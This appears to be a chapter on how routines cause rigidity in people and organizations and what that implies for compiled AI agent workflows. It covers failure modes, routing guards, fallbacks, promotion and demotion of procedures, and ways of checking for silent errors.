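The psychologist Abraham Luchins illustrated the first two losses in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. People practiced on puzzles that could all be solved by filling the second jar, then pouring out enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. Then they had to measure 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3. The practiced method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is quicker. Most people used the longer method. Another puzzle asked for 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3. The practiced method gives 42, and many people failed to see that 28 − 3 solves it.

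Psychologists call this second kind of error *negative transfer*, applying a learned procedure to a problem it does not fit. Reimer, Opwis and Bornstein point out in *Routine Problem Solving in Groups* that groups run the same risk, although routines also save them much of the effort of coordinating.

### A card game for two

In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) studied how a routine forms by having pairs of people play a card game called Target the Two. The game uses the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts and of clubs. Each player holds one card, one lies on a target space, one lies face up beside it, and two lie face down. The pair wins a hand by getting the 2 of hearts onto the target.

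The players take turns swapping the card they hold for one on the board, or passing. One player, the Colorkeeper, can swap with the target only if both cards have the same suit, and the other, the Numberkeeper, only if both have the same number. They cannot talk or see each other's cards, and they earn more by using fewer moves.

If the 4 of clubs is on the target, neither player can replace it directly with the 2 of hearts, because the cards differ in both suit and number. The players need an intermediate card, and there are two short routes.

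| Route | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Clubs route | Colorkeeper puts the 2 of clubs on the target | Numberkeeper replaces it with the 2 of hearts |
| Hearts route | Numberkeeper puts the 4 of hearts on the target | Colorkeeper replaces it with the 2 of hearts |

In Cohen and Bacdayan's card-game experiments, pairs of players developed regular sequences in which each player's move prompted the other's. Cohen (2012) recalls in *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action* that experienced players had their next card ready while waiting for a move they knew was coming. They acted quickly and were slow to forget what they had learned, but they sometimes started a familiar sequence in a situation it did not suit.

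Cohen and Bacdayan attribute all of this to *procedural memory*, the memory for how to do things, such as ride a bicycle. It works fast and needs little conscious attention, so a superficial resemblance to a familiar situation can trigger it. Cohen's favorite example comes from a history of the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet soldiers had orders to land in Havana without attracting attention, so they put on civilian clothes, but then they formed ranks on the dock and marched away.

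### Two groups with different training

The first hands a pair plays can influence which route it prefers later. *Cognitive traps in individual and organizational behavior* (Bonini and Egidi, 1999) describes an experiment by Egidi and Narduzzo with two groups of 30 pairs. One group practiced on 15 hands that were easier to win by the clubs route, and the other on 15 that were easier to win by the hearts route. Both groups then played the same 27 hands, for which the two routes were equally efficient overall. Each group continued to favor the route it had practiced.

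Ten of the 60 pairs used a single route throughout these later hands, and they did better than the pairs that used both. This is probably because players cannot talk and have to guess what their partner's moves mean. If a pair uses both routes and the Colorkeeper swaps for the face-up card, the partner cannot tell whether the Colorkeeper wants that card or is giving up the other one. The move has only one meaning in a pair that always uses the same route. People and programs that depend on a fixed workflow benefit similarly, because they know what it will do next.

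Bonini and Egidi then tested what happens when the familiar route does not suit the hand. They trained 27 pairs on each route and later dealt them some hands designed as traps. In one, a heart was already on the target and the Numberkeeper held the 2 of hearts. The pair only had to get that card to the Colorkeeper, who could have placed it immediately.

But the 2 of clubs lay face up, which was the usual cue for the clubs route. Nine of the 23 pairs that had learned this route well followed the cue. In those pairs, the Colorkeeper picked up the 2 of clubs, and the Numberkeeper kept the 2 of hearts and waited. The Colorkeeper could not put a club on a heart, so the pair was stuck until it undid some moves. In a similar trap for the hearts route, 10 of 21 pairs got stuck.

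Some of these pairs might have made the same moves without any training. More than half the pairs avoided each trap, so people can often depart from a routine when they see it does not fit.

An earlier experiment suggests that narrow practice causes much of the rigidity. In it, 32 pairs played 40 hands with no training that favored one route (Egidi 1994, *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*). Most used each route about half the time, depending on which cards they could see. The few pairs that kept to one route made more errors, whereas in the later experiment such pairs did better. The choice of hands probably explains the difference. Keeping to one route does little harm if both work equally well, but more if the visible cards often favor the other.

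Traces can train a compiler just as narrowly. García-Carrasco and colleagues' compiler had only one alarm request to learn from, and the workflow it produced had no other route to try, whereas the players who learned one route could still notice that a hand was different.

### Faster play with more moves

People also get stuck when they play alone, so the need to coordinate cannot be the whole explanation. In *Target-the-Two* (Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni, 2022), 480 visitors to an Italian music festival each played both roles on a tablet. One route was best in all of the first 16 hands, and each route was best in about half of the next 16.

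Among players who got past the first 16 hands, 19% of those trained on the clubs route and 35% of those trained on the hearts route stayed with it, meaning they used it in at least three quarters of the later hands they completed. The table compares these players with those who switched more often, separating people who had learned the first route well from those who had not.

| | Stayed with the practiced route | Switched more often |
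|---|---|---|
| Learned it well: seconds per hand | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Learned it well: moves per hand | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Learned it less well: seconds per hand | 38.7 | 46.3 |
| Learned it less well: moves per hand | 7.5 | 8.2 |

Players who stuck to one route were clearly faster in both groups. The differences in moves were small enough to be chance, but among weaker learners who finished all 32 hands, those who stuck to one route needed slightly more moves (7.1 compared with 6.6). This mattered because the prize in each session went to the player who completed the most hands, with ties broken by the fewest moves. Attanasi and colleagues conclude that sticking to one route reduced a player's chance of winning overall, even though it saved time.

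The same trade-off applies to a fixed workflow that uses an outdated method. If the alarm workflow takes 0.6 seconds, a few unnecessary steps hardly matter. They matter more if each step costs money or sends someone a message. So a team can't tell whether missing a better method is a serious loss until it knows what that method would save.

### The checklist on Flight 90

A habitual response can do far more harm outside the laboratory. *Habitual Routines in Task-Performing Groups* (Gersick and Hackman, 1990) uses the example of Air Florida Flight 90, which left Washington in heavy snow on January 13, 1982. As the crew went through a checklist, the first officer read out "anti-ice" and the captain answered "off".

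The anti-ice system heats parts of the engines. With it off, ice blocked the probes that measure thrust, so the gauges showed more power than the engines were producing. The plane accelerated too slowly, hit a bridge soon after takeoff and fell into the Potomac River. The crash killed 78 people, including four on the bridge.

Gersick and Hackman suggest that the crew answered out of habit. They usually flew in warm weather, where "off" is almost always the right answer. The recording cannot show what the captain was thinking. Investigators also blamed the decision to take off with snow or ice on the wings, and the captain's failure to stop when the first officer questioned the readings. But the checklist did include the right item, so including a step in a procedure does not guarantee that anyone will think about it.

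Suppose a compiler had built a departure workflow from a thousand flights in warm weather. The heating would have been off in every trace, and the compiler could easily have made that setting a constant. The workflow would then have repeated the crew's mistake on every snowy day. A rule that turned on the heating in cold, wet weather would have done better than the crew, but writing it would have required knowing why the heating was usually off, which the traces alone would not show.

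The first officer saw that something was wrong even though the main thrust gauge showed the value the crew wanted. A program that checked only that gauge would have let the takeoff continue. Code can compare instruments too, but only if someone has decided beforehand which ones should agree.

### When a whole firm stops searching

Besides being used in the wrong situation, a routine can keep an organization from finding something better. Bonini and Egidi describe Levinthal and March's "success trap", in which an organization keeps using what has worked and searches less and less for alternatives. Each decision to use the proven method may be sensible, because its benefits are more certain and arrive sooner, but the organization can still fall behind when conditions change.

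In *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), Benner and Tushman looked for this effect in paint and photography firms over 20 years. To measure how much a firm had standardized its processes, they used its certifications under ISO 9000, a family of quality standards that requires firms to document their procedures and follow them. They used patent citations to measure how much each new invention built on knowledge the firm had already used.

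In both industries, firms with more process management produced more inventions that built on their existing knowledge, and these made up a larger share of all their inventions. Benner and Tushman infer that improving what a firm already does can crowd out exploration, because process management reduces the variation that new methods come from.

The evidence is a correlation, and firms that sought certification may have differed in other ways. A larger share of familiar inventions is not necessarily bad. A paint company can earn a lot from small improvements, while a film company facing digital cameras probably needs something new. The study is more relevant to a company that turns much of its work into fixed procedures than to one that does so for a single alarm workflow.

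Organizations can become more rigid just when they most need to change. *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (Gilbert, 2005) studied how eight newspaper organizations responded to digital media. It separates *resource rigidity*, the failure to change what an organization invests in, from *routine rigidity*, the failure to change how it works.

When newspaper managers saw the internet as a serious threat, they became willing to spend much more on it, but they also concentrated authority, experimented less and relied more on what they already had. The websites they funded largely reproduced the printed paper. Ventures were more likely to develop something different if outsiders helped to shape them and they operated separately from the newspaper. Eight organizations in one industry are too few to show how common this pattern is, but they do show that an organization can spend more on change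 while changing its routines less.

Similarly, a company worried about falling behind might buy the newest model and use it for the remaining AI calls in a workflow designed around an older one, without changing the workflow's steps.

### Which losses carry over to software

People fall back on routines partly because thinking takes effort and threats make them cautious. Neither applies to code, which also doesn't get worse with disuse. But a program with only the clubs route would always get stuck in a trap hand, whereas fewer than half of the trained pairs did.

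People and code differ mainly in what happens when a routine stops making sense. Cohen, Levinthal and Warglien (2014), in *Collective performance*, describe how a person's routine can break down when a situation fits none of their categories. The breakdown may prompt the person to stop acting from habit and think. Code will process an odd case like an ordinary one unless it contains a guard for that case or at least produces an error.

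How much a task loses therefore depends on how many odd cases the guards catch. Suppose an adaptive agent handles 90% of odd cases correctly and the fixed workflow handles none. If guards catch a share d of the odd cases and pass them to the agent, the share that goes wrong is

1 − 0.9d

With no guards, every odd case goes wrong. If the guards catch half of the odd cases, 55% go wrong. If they catch all of them, 10% go wrong, the same as with the agent alone. The second loss, using a worse method, is harder to guard against because the result looks normal.

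An adaptive agent can suffer these losses too, because a person or an agent that could depart from a routine may not do so. In the FlashScript test, the agent with a written skill was free to compare growth rates properly, but it often copied the shortcut in its instructions.

The third loss, the end of improvement, also depends on what the team was doing before. An agent can find different methods on different runs. El Yadouni and Li's traces, for example, showed two ways to find the recipient of a payment request. But an agent does not usually remember what it discovers. If nobody reads the traces or saves the better method, freezing the task gives up only improvements the team would not have kept.

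Once a workflow is automated, the people around it can forget how to do the work themselves. Nelson and Winter argued that organizations remember by doing, and a team that has not handled a refund by hand for two years may no longer know how. If the fallback passes unusual cases to people, they will get the hardest cases with little practice on ordinary ones.

### When the data or the screen changes

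A change in a data format can be worse when it affects only some cases. Suppose a workflow reads dates as day/month, and a supplier switches to month/day. May 20 now arrives as 05/20, and a well-written program will report an error because there is no twentieth month. But March 4 arrives as 03/04, which the program reads as April 3 without reporting an error.

In a year of 365 dates, 221 would cause an error, 132 would silently become a different date, and 12 would stay correct because the day and month numbers are the same. If the supplier switched on March 1 and each record carried that day's date, the first error would not appear until March 13. By then the workflow would have processed 11 days of records with wrong dates.

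An agent might notice that a delivery seems to have arrived a month after the customer signed for it, although it could also misread the date. A fixed procedure could catch the same error if an engineer added a check that compares the two dates, but unlike with the agent, someone would have to think of that check beforehand.

Changes to a screen more often cause visible failures. *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Hammoudi, Rothermel and Tonella, 2016) examines recorded clicks and typing that software replays to test new versions of a website. It classifies 1,065 breakages across 453 versions. Nearly three quarters involved locators, the instructions the program uses to find a button or field. The study predates today's agents, but a workflow that replays clicks still needs a way to find each button.

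Better locators can prevent many of these failures. The script in Průcha and colleagues' experiment kept working when form fields moved, probably because their labels stayed the same. It would presumably have been more likely to fail if the label "Phone number" had changed to "Contact". PreAct checks the screen before each action, so it can stop after some unexpected changes instead of clicking the wrong thing. Neither method helps if a button keeps its name and position but now does something else.

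*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025) tested agents that wrote short programs for common actions on a website, such as searching for a product, and stored them as skills. On other websites, the agents could reuse some of the programs but had to update others that no longer fit. This suggests that some stored work can remain useful after a change if an agent is available to repair the parts that fail. It does not show that a completely fixed workflow would survive the same move, because the agents still chose when to use each skill.

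Most of the experiments in which scripts did better provide little evidence about this risk, because the websites and apps they used stayed the same. To learn how a workflow will handle change, a team has to test it on altered screens and files, including ones that look valid but mean something different.

### When better models arrive

A compiled workflow can also fall behind when nothing around it changes, because it keeps the decisions a model made when it was compiled while newer models keep improving. A team that freezes a task this year may still be using this year's judgment in three years. The simulation by Davis and colleagues supports this objection, since the case for structure there depends on how poorly the firm improvises.

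The objection applies to some decisions much more than others. Subtracting 40 minutes from 7:00 will still give 6:20 when newer models come out, but a rule that sorts complaints by keywords may soon be much worse than a model that reads them. A residual model call falls in between. A team can get some of the benefit of a newer model by giving it the same question and leaving the other steps unchanged, though it still has to test the new model's answers.

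The usual reply is that a team can recompile the whole workflow whenever a better model appears, which may cost very little in computation.

A new compiler may not produce a better method from old traces, because the traces show only what the old agent tried. The team may need to run the new model on the task, compile from those runs, and tell the compiler what the task is for.

The new workflow also needs a review. Suppose a review costs $50 and the task comes up 1,000 times a month. If the team recompiles every three months, the reviews add about 1.7 cents to the cost of each run. If a mistake costs $20 to correct, each new version has to prevent at least three mistakes in its 3,000 runs to cover the cost of its review. A workflow that already makes almost no mistakes may not make three in that many runs.

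Recompiling can also introduce mistakes. The current workflow may contain fixes for problems that appeared only after months of use, and a new compilation could lose those fixes. Before switching, the team should run both versions on the cases that led to them.

The reply works only if someone knows when recompiling is worthwhile, and they can't tell that from a workflow running without errors. One way to find out is to have an agent with the newest model handle one request in 50 in a copy of the app, where its actions have no real effect, and compare its results with the workflow's. At the prices measured for the artist task, this would raise the average cost per request from about 0.002 to 0.007 cents, which is still only 3% of the cost of using the agent for every request.

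At 1,000 requests a month, the team would get 20 comparisons. If the new agent does better in 5% of cases, the team has a 64% chance of seeing at least one such case in the first month. If it does better in only 1%, the team would wait about five months on average to see the first one.

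## How a fixed procedure is reopened when it stops fitting

A team that compares its workflow with a newer agent on one request in 50 will eventually learn that the workflow has fallen behind, but a request that the workflow can't handle may arrive before then and must go elsewhere before the workflow does harm. The system can decline to start the workflow, stop at a guard partway through, hand the unfinished case to an agent or a person, or withdraw the whole workflow after repeated failures. Withdrawing a workflow in favor of a more flexible form is called *demotion*. Moving a task toward a more fixed form on good evidence is called *promotion*.

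### Matching a request to a workflow

In TraceCompiler's design, a router compares each new request with the kinds of requests that the stored workflows handle. It starts a workflow if the match is close enough, and otherwise an ordinary agent does the job. El Yadouni and Li recommend a cautious threshold because a wrong match is much worse than a missed one. After a wrong match, the workflow may carry out the wrong procedure, whereas a missed match only means that the agent does a job the workflow could have done more cheaply.

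Let q be the share of matches that are right, s the saving from a right match and L the cost of a wrong one. Matching is worthwhile only if

qs > (1 − q)L

The artist workflow saves about 0.22 cents per run. If a wrong match costs $20 to fix, the losses exceed the savings once more than about one match in 9,000 is wrong.

Similar wording is a weak basis for such a demanding standard. "Move my wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier" and "move my wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier, but only on weekdays" use nearly the same words, but the compiled alarm workflow suits only one of them. El Yadouni and Li's router would determine when to start a workflow that ends by asking someone for money, but they did not measure how often it chooses correctly.

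Li tested how well requests could be matched to stored programs in PreAct, which compiles one successful run on a screen into a program. With 58 stored phone programs and a threshold Li had tuned, a similarity search found the right kind of program every time and rejected all the unrelated requests. A language model choosing from the same programs was right 75.6% of the time. When it missed, it chose no program, so the agent took over.

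Unrelated requests are easy to reject, however. In a harder test, Li supplied PreAct with programs built from six desktop tasks, then tested it on 30 tasks it had not seen. It solved 56% of them on average, compared with about 67% in a single run without stored programs, though one baseline run is too little to establish the size of the loss. In one case, PreAct chose a program for the Chrome browser for a task in the email program Thunderbird, because both descriptions contained the words "open" and "message".

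A team could add a separate check for near misses. Before the alarm workflow starts, a model could check whether the request contains a condition the workflow does not handle. This would catch "only on weekdays", which a similarity score could easily miss.

### Checking the screen before each action

Conditions called guards can still stop a workflow after it has started. A PreAct program consists of states, each with a guard that the screen must satisfy, and actions that lead from one state to the next. For example, before a program that fills in a contact form types a first name, it looks for a field labeled "First name". If the field is there, the program types the name without calling a model. If a dialog box has covered the form, the program stops and the agent continues from the current screen. PreAct then tries to compile the agent's run into a new program.

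On the website benchmark, replaying a program was 8.5 to 13 times faster than having the agent do the task again. Compiling and checking a program added 162% to the time of the original run on a phone and 217% on a desktop. Li writes that the next use makes up for this added time, but a replay cannot save more than the time of one full run, so it would take at least two replays on the phone and three on the desktop.

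Li also compared programs with and without the check before each action, using 15 phone tasks. In three matched comparisons, programs with the checks solved an average of 0.67 more tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. The apps rarely did anything unexpected during these short tasks, so the checks had few problems to detect. Their main benefit may be that a run stops cleanly when something goes wrong.

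PreAct's other check, rerunning each new program before storing it, made a clearer difference. A program passes only if the benchmark's test confirms that the task is done. Li had PreAct do the same tasks twice, first with no stored programs and then with the programs stored in the first round. The table shows how the number of solved tasks changed.

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Change when PreAct stored only checked programs | Change when it stored every program |
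|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 15 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Desktop | 6 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| Website | 12 | −4.0 | −5.75 |

Without the check, PreAct did worse the second time on all three benchmarks because it relied on faulty programs. The size of the benefit is harder to predict for ordinary work, because Li used the same tests to select the programs and to score them afterward, while a company usually has no ready-made test for a correct result. The benchmarks are also small.

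PreAct did poorly on the website tasks even with the check. Most of these tasks required finding information on a page, such as the top-selling product of a given year, and about 83% of the compiled programs failed the check. When a program failed, PreAct had no program to run, and this version did not call the agent either.

### Handing over an unfinished case

Li then added the missing fallback, so the agent redid the task whenever the check rejected every program. The average number of website tasks solved in the second round rose from 2 to 6.25 out of 12. This matched Muscle-Mem, a system that replays recorded actions without checking the screen and calls an agent when the replay fails. But PreAct still solved one task fewer than in its first round, and the second round used no fewer tokens. The fallback prevented most of the harm from compiling these tasks, but compiling them still brought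 little benefit.

A fallback needs to specify exactly where the case goes next. El Yadouni and Li acknowledge that their paper uses "escalate" to mean three things: passing the request to a general agent, refusing to compile a workflow, and ending a run without asking for money. The difference matters to a person waiting for payment, because if a run ends and nobody receives the case, the workflow has avoided a wrong action but left the job undone.

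Whoever takes over the case also needs to know what has already happened. An agent that takes over a contact form can see which fields are full, but one that takes over a payment task may not be able to tell from the screen whether the payment request has already gone out, and could send it again. The workflow should therefore pass on its log with the original request, and engineers should put as many guards as possible before the first irreversible action.

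Sometimes the system can undo the unfinished work instead. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes how Microsoft's network system saves a device's configuration before changing it. After the change, the system checks the device's health, monitors it for a set period, and restores the saved configuration if the device gets worse. This works for a router, but an email can't be undone once the recipient has read it.

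### Promotion and demotion at Microsoft

Matching, guards and fallbacks deal with one case at a time. If a workflow keeps failing, the team also needs to stop sending it new cases. Malik's *Progressive Crystallization* covers this for Microsoft's cloud network operations, where agents investigate incidents such as faulty devices. Each recurring kind of incident can have a stored procedure in one of three forms.

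| Form | What the model does | Tokens per run | Conditions for promotion to this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-led | Investigates within set limits, with human approval for changes | 10,000 to 50,000 | None: every new kind of incident starts here |
| Fixed steps with model calls | Interprets, classifies or summarizes at certain steps | 1,000 to 5,000 | At least 10 successful runs, no safety violations, the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs, a pass on every test generated from the traces, and no recent human override |
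| Code alone | Nothing | 0 | At least 50 successful runs in the previous form, at least 99% consistency in the model's classifications, rules that cover every input seen so far, a pass on the full set of tests without the model, and human review of the logic |

These are defaults that an operator can change. Malik ties them to each procedure's record, so a procedure does not gain autonomy just because a better model becomes available.

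The run counts alone are weak evidence. By the same calculation as for test results, 10 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and 50 with a rate of up to 6%. If an incident occurs 1,000 times a month, a 6% failure rate would mean 60 failures a month.

A system that restarts its count after each failure and waits for a clean streak provides even less assurance, because almost any procedure will eventually be promoted, even if nobody fixes the causes of its failures. A procedure that fails one time in ten will reach 10 successes in a row after about 19 runs on average, and one that fails one time in 50 will reach 50 in a row after about 87.

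This makes the other conditions more important, though some have similar limits. Fifty runs with one classification each cannot establish 99% consistency, because all fifty could agree even if the true disagreement rate were 6%. A model can also be consistently wrong. The tests come from the traces, so they don't cover cases absent from the traces. Human review can fill some of these gaps, but Malik requires it only for promotion to code alone.

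Demotion works through a *circuit breaker*, a rule that takes a procedure out of use when it fails too often. Malik's breakers respond to failed runs, safety violations and failed tests. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, which broke the code that read it. The system demoted the procedure to the version with model calls, and a model read the new format. After a series of clean runs, the system promoted it back to code alone.

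Demoting the procedure by one level was enough because only the way to read the output had changed. The fixed steps could stay, which took far less work than investigating every incident from scratch. Demotion requires the system to keep the earlier form of each procedure. A team would also have to update any tests that still contain the old format, since a program that reads only the new format would fail them.

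How many failures should trigger a demotion depends on how much harm a failure does. If 1% of runs fail because of brief network faults and the procedure runs 100 times a day, a breaker that trips after one failure has a 63% chance of tripping each day. One that requires five failures in 100 runs has about a 0.3% chance. If a real fault then makes 20% of runs fail, this second breaker will trip after about 25 runs. That delay may be acceptable for a slow report but not for a payment, where one serious mistake should be enough to trip the breaker.

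Demotion also sends work back to agents and people, who need the capacity to handle it. The companion paper describes a second breaker for the whole system, which returns every agent to an advisory role if failures rise across all kinds of incidents. Agents then suggest actions, and people carry them out. At 30,000 incidents a month, engineers would have to handle about 42 an hour, and they may be out of practice.

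### Eight months of results

At launch, agents led practically every run on Microsoft's platform. Eight months later, code alone handled about 45% of runs, fixed steps with model calls handled 30%, and agents led the remaining 25%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so total spending on the agents must have fallen by more than 40%.

The new mix is enough to explain a saving of that size. If an agent-led run uses 30,000 tokens and a run with model calls uses 3,000, the middle of each range, the average falls from 30,000 tokens to

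0.25 × 30,000 + 0.30 × 3,000 = 8,400

This is a 72% reduction. If none of the procedures had gone beyond fixed steps with model calls, the average would have been 9,750 tokens, a reduction of about 68%. So most of the saving probably came from fixing the order of steps instead of letting the agent choose it. Removing the last model calls would have added only about four or five percentage points, so speed and reproducibility are better reasons than token savings to remove them.

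Malik also reports that the platform resolves over 90% of common kinds of incidents by itself. Fewer than 5% of its repairs were unnecessary, and none of these visibly affected customers. But the results come from one organization and one kind of work, with no comparison group. The cost figure describes the whole platform, so other changes over the eight months could have contributed. Malik describes one demotion but doesn't report how often demotions happen or how many bad runs precede them. A team would need both numbers to judge how well the system recovers.

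### When every guard passes

The firmware update was a fairly easy case because the program failed visibly. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers instead, the program might have kept running and read the wrong column. A circuit breaker counts only the failures it detects, so it would have recorded each of these runs as a success. In a *silent failure* like this, the workflow finishes and every guard passes, but the result is wrong.

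Li recorded five programs that did this when PreAct stored programs without checking them. One was the contact program that pressed "Save" without adding a contact. Another left the wrong formula in a spreadsheet cell.

A contact program that Li published shows how guards can miss an action that failed. After typing the first name, the program checks for a field labeled "Last name". That confirms it can continue, but the field is on the form whether or not the first name was entered. After pressing "Save", the program moves to a state called "contact saved", whose condition doesn't include anything to look for on the screen, so the program can reach that state even if the save failed.

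The best remedy here is to check the outcome. A program can search the contacts for the new name and number after every run, which takes very little computation. Since the search only reads data, it is also safe for tasks that should not be repeated. The health checks on Microsoft's network devices serve the same purpose.

El Yadouni and Li point out that an agent that reads an app's documentation on every run can adapt when the app changes, while a compiled workflow that skips the documentation may silently do the wrong thing. Their system cannot detect such changes. A team could have a program compare the current documentation with the version from when the workflow was built and, if they differ, suspend the workflow until someone has reviewed the changes.

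Outcome checks still miss mistakes about what the user wanted. For example, a workflow may save a contact under the wrong person's account and still pass a check that the name and number were saved. To find such mistakes, a team can have a person review a sample of runs or have an agent carry out the same requests in a copy of the app.

The size of the sample determines how much damage accumulates first. If a team checks a random share c of runs, and a check recognizes a wrong result with probability k, each wrong result has a chance ck of being caught. The average number of wrong results up to and including the first one caught is therefore

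1/(ck)

If 2% of runs are checked and the checks never miss a mistake, the procedure will produce an average of 50 wrong results by the time one is caught, however common the failure is. At 1,000 runs a month, a failure in 10% of runs would produce 50 wrong results in two weeks and a failure in 1% would take five months, but the same number of people would be affected.

The table uses the agent's cost on the artist task, 0.22 cents per run, and again assumes that a check detects every wrong result.

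| Share of runs checked by an agent | Average wrong results by the first catch | Added cost per run, in cents |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.22 |

Checking every result uses up everything the workflow saves, but checking 10% of them uses up only a tenth of the saving. If each wrong result costs $20, checking 10% instead of 2% reduces the average loss before detection from $1,000 to $200.

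Parallel agent runs are less reliable than the table indicates, because the agent makes mistakes too. If the agent is wrong in 3% of cases and the workflow in 0.1%, 1,000 comparisons will produce about 30 disagreements caused by the agent and one caused by the workflow, and someone has to examine all 31. The agent may also make the same mistake as the workflow, especially if the same model produced the traces, and then the comparison will show no disagreement.

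A random sample can also take a long time to reach a rare branch. If a branch handles one request in 200 and the team checks 2% of runs, it will see that branch about once in 10,000 requests. Sampling each branch separately avoids this. Checking more runs right after a software update, a new model or an edit to the workflow also helps, since many faults begin with a change. If an update causes 5% of runs to fail, a team that checks the next 50 has a 92% chance of seeing at least one failure.

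### Toyota's routines for changing routines

When a check finds a fault in a procedure, someone has to revise it without introducing new faults. Car plants face this problem whenever they introduce a new model, because thousands of carefully specified jobs change at once. *Flexibility Versus Efficiency?* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1999) examines two model changeovers at NUMMI, a California car plant where workers helped write their own instructions. The plant was unusually efficient and unusually good at changing over. Adler and his colleagues used the case to question a common view in organization theory, that efficiency requires bureaucracy and bureaucracy makes change difficult.

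The study attributes this to four practices. The plant had *metaroutines*, which are standard procedures for changing other procedures. Workers and suppliers contributed improvements during regular production. Workers also had separate periods for production and for improving it. Some teams worked on the changeover while others kept building cars. The study credits training, trust and leadership with making these practices work, so a company that copied only the procedures might not get the same results. The study also covers only one plant.

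For an AI workflow, a metaroutine could specify who receives fault reports, which old cases the revised version has to pass, and how to return to the previous version. People or agents could work on the revision while the existing workflow handled the requests that still fit it. Because code does not notice problems in its own instructions the way NUMMI's workers did, the clerks who see its results would have to notice them, and would need time and permission to suggest changes.

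### Pre-approved changes to medical software

Once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized medical software that uses AI, a significant change to it can require another application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for AI devices, explains how makers can get planned changes approved in advance.

The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects, including benefits and risks. The FDA reviews it along with the application for the device. The maker can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A change outside the plan goes through the usual assessment. Changes also have to stay within the device's intended use (Healthcare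 Dive).

The previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divided the methods into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It also recommended that makers link each planned change to the methods that apply to it, so a general promise to test everything would not be enough.

Pre-approval does not allow the software to change itself as it runs. Healthcare Dive reported in late 2024 that the FDA had authorized change plans but no AI devices that adapt continuously. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports research that found most makers of AI devices did not use the plans between 2023 and 2025. The researchers called this a missed opportunity, though low use could also mean that makers find the plans hard to write or cannot predict which changes they will need.

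Toyota's method standardizes how people make a change but not what they change. An FDA plan also limits what they can change. This stricter method suits repairs that a team can foresee. After Microsoft's firmware update, for instance, such a plan could have allowed a new program for reading the output, as long as it extracted the right values from 200 saved examples and left every other step alone. If people approved those conditions once, later format changes would not each need a full review.

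Such a plan would not cover a change in the workflow's goal. If the network team decided to restart devices less often because restarts were disrupting customers, the program could pass every test on the old examples and still follow the wrong policy. Someone would have to reopen the procedure itself, and a routine like Toyota's is more useful for that than a list of permitted repairs.
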